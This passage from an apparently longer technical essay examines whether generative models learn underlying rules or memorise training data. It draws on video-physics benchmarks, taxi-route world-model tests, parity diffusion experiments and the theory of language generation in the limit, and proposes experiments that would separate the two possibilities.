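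Whether these models learned the rule depends on how precisely they must follow it. They learned more than "opposite sides", since an R² of 0.85 means that the lengths vary together. They hadn't learned the exact relation, though a person looking at the pictures probably wouldn't notice.

### Balls outside the training range

Kang and colleagues studied whether video models imitate their nearest training case. They made two-dimensional simulations of coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. They then trained diffusion transformers to continue a video from its first three frames. They scored each model by measuring the balls' velocities in its generated videos and averaging the differences from the simulator's values.

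Within the training range, the models were almost perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for a small network trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a network with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on videos taken straight from the simulator. With sizes or speeds outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, and more data or larger networks didn't reduce errors of this kind.

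The good result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could do well by interpolating between neighbouring training videos. If a scenario has two quantities to vary, 3 million videos can cover every combination of about 1,700 values of each. Every test video inside the range then has an almost identical training video. Even 30,000 videos can cover about 170 values of each.

The bad result is also open to dispute. The training videos all fit the law of constant velocity, but they also fit a law that holds only for the speeds they contain. Physicists prefer the first because it is simpler and has worked elsewhere, but the model had no such background. A defender of the models can argue that they learned everything the data determined, and that the test measures whether a network has the same inductive bias as physicists. The model evidently doesn't have that bias, which matters a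 great deal if it is to be used as a simulator.

One of their examples is harder to excuse. They trained a model on videos of fast balls and added mirror images of the same videos, so that balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball, the model could reverse its direction after the first few frames, even though every added video obeyed the law and the first frames showed which way the ball was going. In another example, the training set contained red balls and blue squares, and the model turned a red square into a ball. Across such conflicts, the models prioritised colour, then size, velocity and shape. A model that had separated the law of motion from the objects' appearance wouldn't need this order.

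The models generalised far better to new combinations of familiar objects than to unfamiliar speeds. Kang and colleagues made videos that each contained four of eight possible objects, and held out 10 of the 70 combinations for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of test videos that looked physically wrong to human judges fell from 67% to 10%.

### Later tests of video models

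Video generators have improved greatly since 2024 but still show much the same weakness in recent tests. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 video models in November 2026 with pairs of nearly identical starting images. For example, one image shows a box just far enough onto a table to stay there, and the other shows it slightly further out, so that it must fall. A model passes only if it shows the right outcome for both.

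Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3%, and no model passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Scores below chance don't show that the models predict outcomes worse than random guessing, because a model that shows the same outcome for both images passes no pairs, and a video also fails if two AI judges disagree about what happens in it.

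The second test removes most of this ambiguity. It uses four images in which the box moves outwards in equal steps, and only the middle step takes it past the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on the middle one. A vision-language model, which answered in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

Most of the difficulty lies in reading the exact position from the image. The best model's pass rate rose from 18.3% to 73.7% when the prompt included the correct outcome, so it usually could draw a box falling or staying. A program that measured the image came close to the true tipping point, and passing its measurements to a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The models may have learned what happens to unsupported boxes and still be unable to tell which boxes are unsupported.

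*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models do worse when two laws apply in turn and the second starts from the position and speed left by the first. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that these models capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. By that standard, the parity networks fail too, since a few of their images broke the rule late in training. It may be more useful to ask how often a model breaks a rule, and on which inputs.

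### Valid steps without a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues found a similar case in language models (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes of taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed possible turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from these turns, it contained streets that couldn't exist. The models also performed badly when a detour forced them off their usual routes.

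Their tests check whether a model has a coherent map. Such a model should treat two routes that end at the same junction alike, because both allow the same continuations, and should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. Checking single turns can't reveal either kind of error, because most turns are possible from many places.

The same idea applies to parity. When a model generates bits in groups of three, the valid continuations depend only on how many bits the current group already has and whether the number of minus signs among them is even. The beginnings (+,+) and (−,−) should therefore lead to identical predictions, whichever complete groups came before. A model that has started to memorise will predict differently after them, because it uses the earlier groups to identify a particular training string.

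Diffusion models can likewise produce valid samples without having learned the correct function. At a noise level of σ = 0.2, the population denoiser moves the group (+,+,−), which has odd parity and is therefore invalid, to (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), the average of the three valid groups that differ from it in one bit. But at low noise, as the stray invalid images showed, Wang and colleagues' trained network still pulls points to the nearest string, valid or not. Its samples are valid only because the sampler has normally moved away from invalid strings before the noise gets that low.

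Noise this weak almost never changes the sign of a bit, so training rarely includes an input close to an invalid string, and the network has little opportunity to learn otherwise. Although the samples follow the rule, the function that generates them follows it only for inputs that usually arise in training and sampling.

### Generating a language without identifying it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generating valid strings can be possible even when finding the rule is not. They start with a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings, and one of them is the true language K. An adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, and every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string of its own. It *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, every output is a string in K that has not yet been revealed. The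 algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on whether its outputs were right.

The theorem is that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates. Mark Gold introduced an older task in 1967, in which an algorithm must name the right language and, after some step, never be wrong again. He proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages.

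A simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example shows the difference between identifying the rule and generating valid strings. The strings are integers, and the candidates are "all integers" and "all integers from −n upwards" for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If this never ends, every integer appears and the answer is "all integers", yet the algorithm has guessed wrongly infinitely often. Generating a new valid integer is trivial, because one more than the largest number revealed so far belongs to every candidate.

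*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why an algorithm for general lists fails if it discards every candidate that lacks a revealed string and generates from the first one left. If a candidate listed before K contains all of K and more, no string from K will ever rule it out, so the algorithm stays with a language that is too broad.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by looking for candidates that lie inside all the earlier ones still left, which they call *critical*. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t candidates and outputs a new string from the last critical one.

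This works because only finitely many candidates are listed before K, and each one that lacks some string of K drops out when that string appears. After that, all the remaining earlier candidates contain K, so K is critical. Any later critical candidate must then lie inside K, so its strings are valid. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the result as a nested sequence of languages that eventually includes K. The algorithm never detects when it has reached that stage.

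In this formal setting, new and valid samples do not show that the rule was learned. Suppose the language is either all strings or all strings of even length. A generator that outputs only even-length strings is correct from the first step in both cases. All its samples can be new and valid, though it has no information about which rule is true.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to trained networks. It assumes that every candidate language is infinite, which excludes the list of training samples, but for a network that list is the main alternative to the rule. Someone also has to supply the candidates, which act as an inductive bias. If there are infinitely many candidates, the theorem gives no number of samples that is always enough. If there are finitely many, such a number exists, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that it doesn't depend on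 which language is true or on the order of the strings.

### The cost in breadth

The generator in the last example is safe, but if the language is all strings, it never produces those of odd length. In general, the algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of K, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare with *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. Early on, the algorithm can also generate from a language that is too broad. They left open whether such a trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable.

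*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that later work settled, for a large family of language models, whether a generator can eventually avoid all invalid strings and still cover the whole language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that for most collections of languages, no generator in that family can do both.

The impossibility depends on the learner seeing only valid strings. If the adversary also had to reveal every invalid string, labelled as such, one of them would eventually contradict any candidate language that was too broad. The learner could then identify K by always choosing the first candidate not yet ruled out. Images with the wrong number of dots may have been so useful because they supplied information that no number of correct images could.

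The breadth of a model's samples matters more than their novelty in judging whether it learned the rule. A model that produces new and valid samples from only a small part of the language could be using a much narrower rule, but a narrower rule can't explain samples that cover the whole language with the right frequencies. For parity, though, there are too many valid images to check this coverage directly.

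### Tests that would separate the two sides

A better test of recombination needs a rule that is easy to learn but has more valid parts than the training set can contain. One could divide the 36 bits into two halves of 18 and require exactly nine +1s in each. Each half then has 48,620 valid patterns, and 4,096 training images would contain only about 16% of them. A model that pasted together halves from its training set could still make millions of new, valid images, so the memorisation ratio wouldn't detect this. But none of its halves would be new, compared with about 84% for a perfect learner. This experiment should be practical, since diffusion networks learn counting rules quickly.

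The same data would allow a version of the Flip Test for autoregressive models. The model would be given the first 17 bits of a half, eight of them +1, so that the last bit must be +1. If one −1 among the 17 is changed to +1, the last bit must change to −1. If a +1 and a −1 are swapped instead, the last bit must stay the same, even though more positions in the string have changed. A model that counts the +1s should get both cases right, while one that relies on similar training strings should often get the second wrong.

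For diffusion models, researchers could compare the network with the population denoiser, which has a known formula for parity. They would need to test inputs close to invalid strings at low noise, where Wang and colleagues' networks appear to make errors. Training the network on extra inputs of that kind would show whether it can't represent the rule there or its earlier training just never required it to.

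For rules about lengths, it would help to report the whole distribution of the model's errors alongside that of the training pictures, measured the same way. If the model's errors centre on zero and shrink as the resolution rises, the model has learned the right relation but draws it imprecisely. If they centre on another value at every resolution, it has learned a different relation.
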